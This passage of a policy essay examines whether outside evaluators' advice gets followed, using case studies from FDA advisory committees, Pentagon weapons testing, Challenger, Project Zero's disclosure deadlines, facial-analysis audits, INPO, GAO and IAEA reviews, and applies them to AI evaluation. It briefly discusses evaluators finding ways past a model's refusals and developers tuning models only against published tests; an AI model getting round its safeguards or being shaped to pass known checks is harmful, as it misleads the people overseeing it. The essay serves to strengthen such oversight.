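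In June 2021 the FDA approved it anyway. The agency used a faster route called accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit but could sell the drug in the meantime. Several committee members resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be the worst FDA approval decision he could remember. Kesselheim also co-wrote the Daval study, so its interpretation comes partly from a participant in the dispute, although anyone can check its counts against public records.

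Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, took a view closer to the committee's. In April 2022 it limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, which removed most of the market. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial that the FDA had required as a condition of approval, without having confirmed the drug's benefit. Biogen said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was not due to safety or effectiveness.

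An AI evaluator would probably have less influence than the FDA's advisory committees, because the committees advise a regulator rather than the company selling the product. A committee that reported only to a drug's maker, such as Biogen, would be a closer comparison. A new drug also stays off the market until the FDA approves it, whereas an AI model is released unless its developer stops it.

### The Pentagon's test office

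The US Defense Department both buys its weapons and judges whether they are ready, and its officials often want a programme to go ahead. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it was worried about this conflict of interest. The office is part of the department but does not report to the people who develop and buy weapons.

Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon cannot move beyond low-rate initial production, the early batches, until the military has completed realistic tests of it, though the weapon does not have to pass them. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must also report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress before full production. The report covers whether the weapon is "effective", meaning that ordinary troops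 can accomplish the mission with it, and "suitable", meaning roughly that it is reliable, safe and maintainable enough for use in the field.

The office's reports are often unfavorable. By late 2007 it had reported on 144 systems and judged 103 of them suitable, but not the other 41 (28%), according to DOT&E's *FY 2007 Annual Report* (2007). The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) covers 52 systems that the office reported on between 2006 and 2011. Half had missed their reliability thresholds and the office judged 30% unsuitable, but the Pentagon put all 52 into full production.

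In these 16 cases, an "unsuitable" rating was a finding about the weapon, not a request that the Pentagon cancel it. A tank that breaks down too often may still be better than the one it replaces. But the rating evidently did not stop production, even when the office had found serious faults. *Weapons Testing* (1988), an early Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of six weapons, likewise found that the Pentagon's testing office had some impact on testing and "minimal impact on major production decisions".

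In one well-documented case, the Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 tank even though DOT&E had judged it unreliable and unsafe. During tests in 1993, the turret and main gun moved without any command from the crew, the machine gun fired by accident, hot surfaces burned people who touched them, and the batteries kept failing. From the same tests, the Army's own testers had concluded that the tank was suitable.

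The Army then argued that it did not need to test the tank again. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), DOT&E won this argument through a letter from the Secretary of Defense that accompanied DOT&E's report to Congress. The Army changed the design and returned to testing in 1995, when the turret again moved by itself and the tank lost power. Testers suspended the trial while engineers made more changes. When testing resumed in July 1996, the safety problems did not recur, and the tank earned a suitable rating.

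DOT&E's advice led to added safeguards but not a delay. The evidence that the advice made a difference is unusually good, because the Army had said in advance that it saw no need for the tests that caught the turret problem a second time. The drawback of approving first was that the Army could go on receiving tanks with known faults for up to three years.

DOT&E's work on the C-17 transport plane led to a restriction on mass parachute drops. The Air Force wanted to wait until after the production decision to test a mass drop, but DOT&E insisted on testing one earlier. The tests showed that turbulence could make parachutes collapse when the planes flew in close formation. The Pentagon still approved production, but the Army withheld permission for mass drops from close formation. The planes had to fly five and a half minutes apart, so a large drop took two and a half hours instead of the thirty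 minutes or so the Army wanted.

A mixed report also leaves room for selective quotation. In November 2000, DOT&E judged the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, effective but not suitable. It wanted more tests, including tests of a loss of lift during descent that had contributed to a crash that killed 19 Marines that April. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon told reporters that the report by the office's director, Philip Coyle, supported production, and that the Secretary of Defense had probably not heard about it yet.

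Five days later, another Department of Defense spokesman said the official in charge of the decision had asked for more data and would reschedule. On 11 December a second Osprey crashed, killing four Marines, and the Pentagon postponed full production. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* attributes the postponement to GAO's own findings. It is hard to attribute it to any single cause, because a critical test report, an audit and a fatal crash all came within months of each other.

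Sometimes the report arrives when there is little left to decide. The Pentagon approved full production of the F-35 fighter on 12 March 2024, after the programme had delivered more than 990 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone*. DOT&E had issued its report only the month before. The Project On Government Oversight, a group that campaigns against waste in military spending, obtained a censored copy. It wrote in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the aircraft had met only one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintenance, and that the design of its gun kept it from hitting targets. The censors had blacked out DOT&E's overall verdict. Outside testers of an AI model that thousands of employees already use would also be reporting late.

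DOT&E's only veto is over test plans. The military cannot start operational tests until the office approves how it will run them. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined how this worked for 454 programmes over five years. Military officials named 42 that had had serious disputes with the office. The auditors studied ten of these closely, found that the office had valid concerns in all ten, and reported that many of the disputes had ended or would end in its favour. Settling two of the ten involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs. The office thus won expensive disputes about testing, where it could withhold approval, while its bad ratings stopped none of the 52 weapons from going into production. Part of the difference must be that the military loses less by running an expensive test than by cancelling a weapon.

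Officials who run weapons programmes have long complained about the time and money these tests take. In 1994 the Pentagon asked Congress to change the law in ways that would have reduced the office's authority, but Congress did not. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to no more than 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

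In his memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth justified the cuts on grounds of efficiency and described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law. He put the savings at $300 million a year. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Efficiency may be the real reason, so the cuts do not prove that the Pentagon punished the office for its findings.

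The effect on the office's work is clearer. In interviews for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff, who had 173 programmes to oversee, said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The law still requires the office to report to Congress, but when its staff are overstretched, its reports are less likely to include findings that would embarrass a programme.

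### The warning before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that the next morning would be too cold for a launch. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and cold rubber was slow to spring back and close a gap. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C), a worrying amount of hot gas had got past them. Forecasters now expected a night well below freezing. On a conference call, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on that flight. The wait might have been short, but NASA had already postponed the launch several times.

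The warning went to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the data and asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Another, George Hardy, was appalled by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto at that moment.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, again argued against the launch. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and when the call resumed, they recommended launching. NASA asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Thiokol faxed a signed copy.

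Marshall's managers did not pass the engineers' objections on to the more senior NASA officials who would approve the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also thought the officials in charge would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

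The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, a weakness AI evaluators will recognise. They had data from few cold flights, and gas had also got past the seals on a warm one. The managers on the call ended up asking for proof that the launch was dangerous, when they would normally have asked the contractor to show that it was safe.

A tally of how often decisions followed advice would count Challenger as a success for the adviser, because Thiokol's final written recommendation was to launch and NASA launched. Pressure had changed the advice before anyone recorded it. Thiokol's engineers worked for a supplier, so they had less protection than an independent evaluator would. But if an evaluator hopes to sell other services to the developer, its managers might also want to soften a finding. Comparing the evaluator's first draft with its final report would reveal more than the share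 of its recommendations that the developer adopted.

### Accepting the fix and refusing the delay

How often decision-makers follow advice not to proceed depends mainly on who they are. When an advisory committee voted against a new drug, the FDA withheld approval over the following year in 88% of cases. The Pentagon went ahead with every weapon that its test office rated unsuitable between 2006 and 2011. When the FDA refuses a drug, it leaves things as they were, but the Pentagon has usually spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon before the report arrives. AI developers' position is more like the Pentagon's.

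Nobody has consistently counted conditional approvals across many decisions, so the evidence comes from smaller sets of cases. In its 1997 review of 13 weapons, GAO named three that the Pentagon put into full production despite an unfavourable report: the M1A2, the C-17 and Joint STARS, a radar plane. In all three cases, the reports also led the military to agree to further tests that DOT&E wanted. GAO chose these cases, so this combination of production and further testing might be less common in a random sample.

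Joint STARS had met only 18 of its 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing. The document that approved its production also ordered tests of the shortcomings DOT&E had found. The Pentagon had therefore acknowledged the plane's problems in writing and decided not to delay production because of them.

The FDA has followed its advisers less often when they explicitly asked for a delay than it has overall. In three of the votes that Daval and colleagues studied, the committee advised the FDA to wait for the results of a clinical trial. The agency waited in one case, a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab. It approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the results came in. Three votes are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the FDA sometimes goes ahead even when its advisers have specified what evidence to wait for.

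Test findings can still delay a launch when the product plainly does not work. DOT&E (2014) reviewed 115 weapons programmes that had slipped by at least six months and found that tests had exposed a performance problem in 87 of them. The office has an interest in blaming delays on faulty weapons, since its critics blame them on testing. The review also leaves out programmes that had problems and stayed on schedule, so it does not show how often a bad result causes a delay. It does suggest that programme managers will wait when they agree that something is broken. The engineers who have to make the repair are often the first to agree, and they see a failed test as a practical problem they know how to fix.

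An AI evaluator that finds a way around a model's refusals should expect the developer to be more likely to patch the weakness than to postpone the launch. If the model is dangerous until the patch works, the evaluator needs to ask the developer to patch it and not to release it until a retest shows that the patch works.

A condition that the developer can meet after launch is much less useful unless someone checks that it was met. The Army's first repairs to the M1A2 failed, and it found out because DOT&E had insisted on another round of tests. Aducanumab was on the market for more than two years, and its confirmatory trial ended without establishing whether the drug helped patients.

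## Whether publicity makes advice stick

The Pentagon's test office could take its objections to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. An AI evaluator usually has no comparable authority to appeal to, but it can sometimes publish its findings, and then other people can put pressure on a developer that ignores its advice. Customers can switch to a competitor, journalists can keep asking about the problem, and employees can object to working on the product. If someone gets hurt, a lawyer can show the court that the company had been warned. Legislators can hold hearings or write new rules. The evaluator can't do most of these things itself, but a company that fears them may fix a problem before the evaluator publishes.

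*AI auditing* (2024), a review of how people audit AI systems, rates journalists' audits as high in impact, citing new legislation and changes in company policy. The rating is the reviewers' own judgement and may have been skewed, because investigations that led to a law are easier to remember than those that had no effect. The review is more cautious about one corporate audit, because Facebook committed to a new advertising system that would respect civil rights but the reviewers had no information on whether it had made the change.

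Publishing advice is often not enough to get it followed. US accident investigators and Meta's Oversight Board both publish their recommendations, and recipients still don't follow many of them. Software security and facial analysis are better tests of publicity's effect, because outsiders can measure whether the product changed.

### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

A security researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software can report it to the company or project that makes the software but can't force a fix. For over a decade, researchers at Google let software makers decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

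Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives the vendor 90 days to release a patch, then publishes the technical details even if there is no patch. Its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, also gave users time to install patches. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, Project Zero published the details 30 days later, on day 77. A vendor that needed slightly more than 90 days could ask for a 14-day grace period. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days to patch it.

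Project Zero reports that by July 2025, vendors had patched 95.5% of 2,131 flaws before it published the details. Of the 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when Project Zero introduced a grace period, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. These counts leave out the few flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022), writing for Project Zero, reported that vendors had fixed 351 of 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021 and refused to fix 14.

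Vendors would have patched many of these flaws without a deadline, so the 95.5% doesn't measure the deadline's effect. Project Zero reports that one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name either vendor and may have picked its most flattering examples.

Early figures from Google (2015) are less convincing than they look because they count only flaws that vendors had already fixed. Vendors had fixed 85% of 154 such flaws within 90 days, and the share was 95% among the 73 that Project Zero had filed and vendors had fixed since October 2014. Google took this as a sign that deadlines were working. But it published the figures in February 2015, so they left out any flaw filed in November that took six months to fix.

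Differences among vendors are more informative. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft took an average of 83 days to fix a flaw and needed the grace period for 15 of 80 flaws. Its engineers were evidently working close to the limit, so the deadline probably sped up their fixes, although Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly patch schedule slowed them down. Developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, took 25 days on average and would presumably have been quick without a deadline.

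Across all vendors, the average time to patch fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, while the 90-day limit stayed the same. Schoen suspects that vendors had become used to deadlines and learned from one another. The team's researchers choose their own targets, so a shift towards software that is easier to patch could also have lowered the average.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tried to isolate the effect of disclosure statistically. They compared how quickly vendors patched publicly known flaws and flaws known only to the vendor, accounting for secret flaws that became public before a patch was ready. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

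Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes their data, but its results are harder to interpret. It covers 2,242 records from 2001 to 2003, 2,081 of which ended in a patch. In the raw data, vendors patched public flaws more slowly than secret ones. The blogger suggests this is because people who found dangerous flaws tended to keep them private, and vendors fixed the dangerous ones first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concludes that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. The estimated gap was about 90% for the least severe flaws and 13% for the most severe.

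However, the post's coefficients seem to contradict this conclusion. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient for private reporting should mean faster patches, and the blogger's average coefficient is positive. The blogger may have mislabelled the variable or misread the result. The 35% figure is therefore unreliable and does not confirm the original finding, which describes vendors of more than twenty years ago.

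A deadline achieves less when the recipient has too few people to do the work. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Anthropic had a 90-day deadline but did not always enforce it. The company said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had not yet published some serious flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

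The 12% isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's 95.5%. Many of Anthropic's reports were recent, and 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an independent check, so they might include false alarms. Even so, Apple or Microsoft can assign more engineers to a flaw when a deadline approaches, which a project with two volunteers usually can't do. The leading AI developers are more like Apple and Microsoft in this respect.

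Both organisations are shortening their deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress and asks for more time. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report in nearly every case, whether or not the vendor has released a patch, and will reduce this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw and lets them work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. Keeping a flaw quiet therefore protects users for less time than it used to.

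Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but this will no longer affect when it publishes. The team used to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. It now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it doesn't have time for these negotiations. AI evaluators could face the same argument over whether a new filter works. If they set the publication date in advance, they can describe the filter and its weaknesses without first getting the developer to agree.

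Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline could backfire. Their engineers might fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones that had no deadline, and vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero says that some vendors have already prioritized its reports at the expense of others, so some of the fast fixes in its figures may have delayed fixes to other flaws. Similarly, an AI developer could spend the last week before a launch fixing the weakness that an evaluator is about to publish instead of a worse one.

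### Naming companies in facial analysis

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and named all three. The software was almost perfect on lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women exceeded 30%, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

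*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament from several countries. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.72 and 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, both significantly worse than those of the companies in the first audit.

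Amazon and Kairos could have read Gender Shades and tested their own products, but they still had large error rates for darker-skinned women months later. That makes it unlikely that the whole industry was about to solve the problem anyway. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only five companies, and nobody chose at random which ones to name.

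The comparison also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of information. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii learned from the audit exactly where their products failed, and a private report might have prompted some of the same repairs. Still, the change was large enough that the audit very likely had some effect, even if it only led the companies to make the repairs sooner.

Amazon's later behaviour strengthens the case. Amazon had been in the comparison group until the 2019 study named it and exposed it to public criticism. It then released an updated version of its product, as Microsoft had done earlier, according to *Saving Face* (2020). When auditors tested several facial analysis tasks, both companies had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which earlier audits had embarrassed them. Large gaps remained in other tasks.

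The companies may therefore have improved only what they expected auditors to measure. This is a reason for AI evaluators to keep some tests secret and change them between rounds, since a developer that trains its model to resist published attacks may leave it just as vulnerable to others.

These error rates are too old to use in judging current products. *Two-Face* (2021) noted that later audits of the same and other companies still found disparities between groups. It counted IBM's decision to stop developing facial recognition as a positive effect of such studies. IBM announced that decision in June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, when many people were demanding limits on police technology. The audits probably contributed, but it is impossible to say how much. Researchers have since moved on to AI-generated images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, for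 example, measures gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

### Private ratings in nuclear power

An adviser can have influence without publishing its findings, as in the American nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential. According to Claims Journal (2010), it relies on highly critical private reviews and the involvement of chief executives, rather than on federal authority, fines or public embarrassment.

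INPO's inspectors compare each plant with the rest of the industry. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place describes how a plant can compare its reactors with one another and head office can compare all the company's plants with other companies' plants. When inspectors find a large enough gap, they write it up as an area for improvement.

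Chief executives then have to discuss the evaluations in front of their peers. They meet several times a year, attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is mandatory, and executives with poorly performing plants must answer for them. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal plants. His company ran both, so his general attentiveness doesn't explain the difference. But this is one executive's account, and it shows only that Morris paid attention, not that the plants became safer.

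Plant owners also have a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires them to help pay for a serious accident at any company's plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers and led the industry to create INPO. He also writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory. His explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it, since he gives no figures for the effect of insurance and is very hostile to the federal regulator.

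The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can fine a plant or shut it down. A manager who ignores INPO risks having federal inspectors find the same fault later. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as having "ample authority" to press individual members to change. The NRC has had power over the plants throughout INPO's existence, so nobody has seen how well INPO's private pressure would work alone.

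The industry's record doesn't show how much INPO contributed. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports twenty years of improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits INPO, the regulator, the companies' own safety culture and a change in how the NRC weighs risks. Because INPO's ratings are secret, outsiders can't check whether plants with bad ratings improved faster than the others.

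Peer pressure also works only on companies that join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are resisting membership. AI developers would probably be harder to organise than the old utilities were, because they don't pay for one another's accidents and they compete fiercely for the same customers. A disaster at one company could still bring strict regulation for all of them, which gives their chief executives some reason to care about a rival's bad results.

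### Whether publicity makes companies less open

A company may respond to the threat of publication by showing evaluators less. Engineers who expect to see their remarks in a report will choose their words carefully, and lawyers may allow access only to what the contract requires. INPO's members probably accept harsh reviews partly because the public never sees them. Companies withholding information could be a bigger problem in AI than it was in software security or facial analysis. Project Zero can examine programs that anyone can install, and Buolamwini and her co-authors could test services already on sale. An evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, and the contract may restrict what the evaluator publishes.

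Experience with software suggests that companies will tolerate publicity if they know what to expect. Vendors have continued to work with Project Zero for more than a decade, and its researchers help them write patches. When vendors complained that a deadline had fallen two days before a scheduled update, the team introduced the grace period. It has made an exception and extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that took 216 days to deal with.

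Vendors have less choice than AI developers, however, because Project Zero can examine their products without their cooperation. An AI developer can keep outsiders away from an unreleased model, but would find this harder after launch, and evaluators could then tell the public that it had refused them earlier access.

Evaluators can also publish their results and keep other material private. Customers and legislators need to know which model the evaluators tested, how it performed and which problems remain, but rarely what an engineer said in a meeting. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Project Zero began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, while holding back the technical details. An AI evaluator could likewise announce that it had found a serious weakness in a particular model and would publish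 its results on a given date.

Holding back details matters even more when a finding could help criminals. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unpatched flaw did little harm, because turning its report into a working attack took considerable skill, and anyone that skilled could find other flaws. Silvanovich's account of what AI now does for attackers weakens this argument. The argument is weaker still for a method of getting past a model's refusals, which may be a few lines of text that anyone can copy. The evaluator can report that the attack worked, and how often, without publishing those lines.

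AI evaluation has too short a history to show whether developers give less access to evaluators who publish more. The objection that publicity reduces access is strongest for internal records and candid conversations, where companies have a lot to lose and can easily say less. It is a much weaker reason to keep test results secret, because a developer that has fixed a problem will often want people to know.

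### The conditions for success

Publicity worked best when it named the company responsible. Amazon could ignore an audit of its rivals but responded when researchers published its own error rate. A report that "several leading models" failed a test would let every developer assume or pretend that its own model was not among them.

The companies' results were also easy to compare. Raji and Buolamwini tested all five on the same photographs, so a customer could see which products were worse without understanding how any of them worked. INPO gives executives similar comparisons in private. If each developer describes a different test in its own system card, readers and journalists can't tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

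The people who see the results must also be able to hurt the company or help its rivals. For facial analysis, those people were customers and the press. Software vendors also had to worry about attackers, which gave them an unusually strong reason to act quickly. INPO's audience is chief executives whose companies may have to help pay for an accident. The audience therefore doesn't have to be the general public, but a report that only specialists read is unlikely to worry a developer unless those specialists advise its customers or a government.

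A deadline helps because it gives the company a reason to act now. Gender Shades set no deadline for repairs, and the companies still released new versions within seven months, so a deadline isn't always necessary. But an AI developer could replace its model in less time than that. Project Zero's deadline mostly takes effect before publication, since vendors usually finish the patch first.

Nearly all of this evidence is about repairs to products already on sale. IBM did leave facial recognition altogether, but more than two years after Gender Shades and under pressure from many sources. The evidence therefore gives more reason to expect publicity to improve safeguards than to delay a launch. To influence the launch itself, an evaluator would need to tell the developer, while there is still time to change the plan, that it will publish its results by launch day.

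## Whether follow-up tracking and legal duties make advice stick

A company can wait out a warning if it expects the press to lose interest. Follow-up tracking makes waiting harder because the adviser records the status of each recommendation and returns to check it. A duty to respond goes further by requiring the recipient to answer by a deadline, though it can still reject the recommendation. Legislators can also require the change itself, which makes it a legal obligation rather than advice.

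### The audit office's open list

The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) points out that GAO, the US government's audit office, cannot compel federal agencies to act. GAO therefore puts a lot of work into reminding them.

Before GAO publishes a report, the agency usually sees a draft and can object to it, and GAO prints the objections in the final version. The head of the agency then has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done. GAO staff then contact the agency at least once a year and post the status of each recommendation in a public database, according to Mixon's *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. The database lists more than 5,000 open recommendations. Members of Congress can use it to prepare for hearings, and they can withhold money from an agency that does nothing.

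GAO used to report the share of its recommendations that agencies had implemented within four years. That rate was between 75% and 77% from fiscal year 2020 to 2023 and fell to 70% in 2024. In 2025 GAO switched to a five-year window and reported 77%, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report*. It explained that agencies keep working on its recommendations in the fifth year, which had historically added about four percentage points. The 2025 rate is therefore not directly comparable to the 77% reported for 2022. The 2024 and 2025 rates probably cover the same recommendations, those from fiscal 2020. If so, agencies implemented 70% of them within four years and another 7% in the fifth.

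It is hard to tell how much of this is due to GAO's tracking, because GAO tracks all its recommendations and leaves no untracked group for comparison. The best available evidence is a study of more than 40,000 recommendations that GAO made between 1983 and 2014, by William Eggers and Steve Berman of the consulting firm Deloitte. They told the Lincoln Network's *How Can Congress Improve GAO's Performance?* (2021) that agencies had implemented over 80% and that the rate was very stable. Procedural reforms during those three decades had little effect on the rate, and agencies did not become more likely to comply when GAO examined the same area repeatedly.

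GAO has since added more reminders. In 2015 it began writing to department heads each year about the recommendations it considers most important, and in 2025 it sent 31 of these letters. The implementation rate averaged about 77% over the ten years that Mixon describes, so there is no sign that the letters raised it. The Deloitte study may have counted differently, and GAO's advice may have become harder to follow, as GAO believes. But the record gives little reason to expect that an adviser who already follows up will get much more advice implemented by following up more.

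The letters let outsiders see what happens to the advice that matters most. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) is a series with one letter for each agency, and seven of the letters give these counts:

| Agency | Priority recommendations at the start | Implemented since | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | 79 | 17 (22%) | May 2025 to July 2026 | GAO |
| Homeland Security | 39 | 5 (13%) | May 2025 to July 2026 | GAO |
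| Office of Management and Budget | 37 | 11 (30%) | August 2024 to August 2026 | GAO |
| Treasury | 32 | 4 (13%) | August 2025 to June 2026 | GAO |
| Internal Revenue Service | 26 | 1 (4%) | September 2025 to June 2026 | GAO |
| Office of Personnel Management | 14 | 3 (21%) | August 2025 to July 2026 | GAO |
| General Services Administration | 8 | 2 (25%) | May 2025 to July 2026 | GAO |

Together the seven agencies implemented 43 of 235 recommendations, or 18%, over periods of nine months to two years. This doesn't show that the letters fail, because GAO writes them about advice that agencies have not yet taken, so easy items that agencies dealt with at once never reach the list. Still, an overall rate of 77% would mislead someone who cared mainly about the important items.

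The length of such a list is a poor guide to progress. The Defense Department's list shrank by 26 items, from 79 to 53, but the department had implemented only 17. GAO had removed the priority label from 16 others and added seven new items. An AI evaluator that keeps a public list should likewise record why it removed each item.

Tracking probably helps most with advice that takes a long time to adopt. In 2016 GAO found that student borrowers, especially in the Pacific time zone, had trouble reaching the call centres that handle their loans, and it recommended minimum opening hours. The Education Department set them in October 2024. If GAO had stopped tracking the recommendation after five years, it would have recorded it as not adopted. GAO also requires its staff to document a cause-and-effect link before they claim credit for a benefit. This requirement is closer to the counterfactual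 test than an adoption rate is, but GAO is still judging its own work.

### Return visits to nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviews the safety of nuclear power plants at a government's request. A team of senior experts from other plants, regulators and technical organisations watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with the IAEA's safety standards. The team makes a recommendation where the plant falls short of a requirement, and a suggestion where it meets the requirements but could do better.

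About 18 months after an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission, three to five reviewers return to the plant. They interview staff, read documents and walk through the plant, then grade each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or making insufficient progress, according to IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* IAEA's *OSART Mission Highlights 2016-2018* covers 14 of these return visits, which reviewed 228 issues. Plants had resolved 52% of the issues, made satisfactory progress on 46% and made insufficient progress on 2%.

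The IAEA prefers to combine the top two grades, and reports that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of findings in 35 return visits from 2012 to 2018. IAEA officials cite this as proof that the reviews work. The 52% resolved is the more useful figure, because a plant making satisfactory progress still has the problem. Plants resolved 47% of recommendations, which are generally more serious, and 55% of suggestions. The gap is small, but it fits the pattern at GAO, where agencies are slow to carry out the most important advice.

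These reviews resemble AI evaluation more closely than accident investigations do. The host asks for the review and can prepare for it. The reviewers depend on the host's cooperation, cannot close the plant, and don't rank it against others. They first give their report only to the plant's owner, the regulator and the IAEA. After 90 days the IAEA lifts the restriction unless the host country objects, which gives that country something like a veto over publication. Leading AI developers invite METR or Apollo Research on similar terms.

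The 52% is also limited as evidence because the reviews are by invitation. Governments and operators that ask for criticism are more likely than others to act on it, and a plant that had done nothing could decline to invite the team back. The return visit may still matter a lot, because staff know roughly when the reviewers will come back and that they will ask about each issue, which gives managers a reason to finish the work before then. But every plant in the sample expected a return visit, so nobody can compare them with plants that didn't.

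The results at least show that advice can lead to repairs at a plant that has not had a disaster. The memory of a disaster elsewhere may have helped. The IAEA added accident management to its standard reviews after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, and one of the 14 return visits was to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which is owned by the same company as Fukushima Daiichi.

Some of the IAEA's reviews take place before a plant starts up. A team visited the first nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates in 2017, three years before it began operating, and later reviewers found that the plant had resolved all the issues the team raised, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*. This example is encouraging, but the plant also needed a licence from the country's regulator, so its managers had an extra reason to fix problems, one that AI developers usually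 lack.

An AI evaluator could make similar return visits at much shorter intervals, retesting just before launch and again a few weeks later. It would need to agree on the retests with the developer before the first test, while the developer still wanted the evaluation to happen.

### Deadlines for an answer

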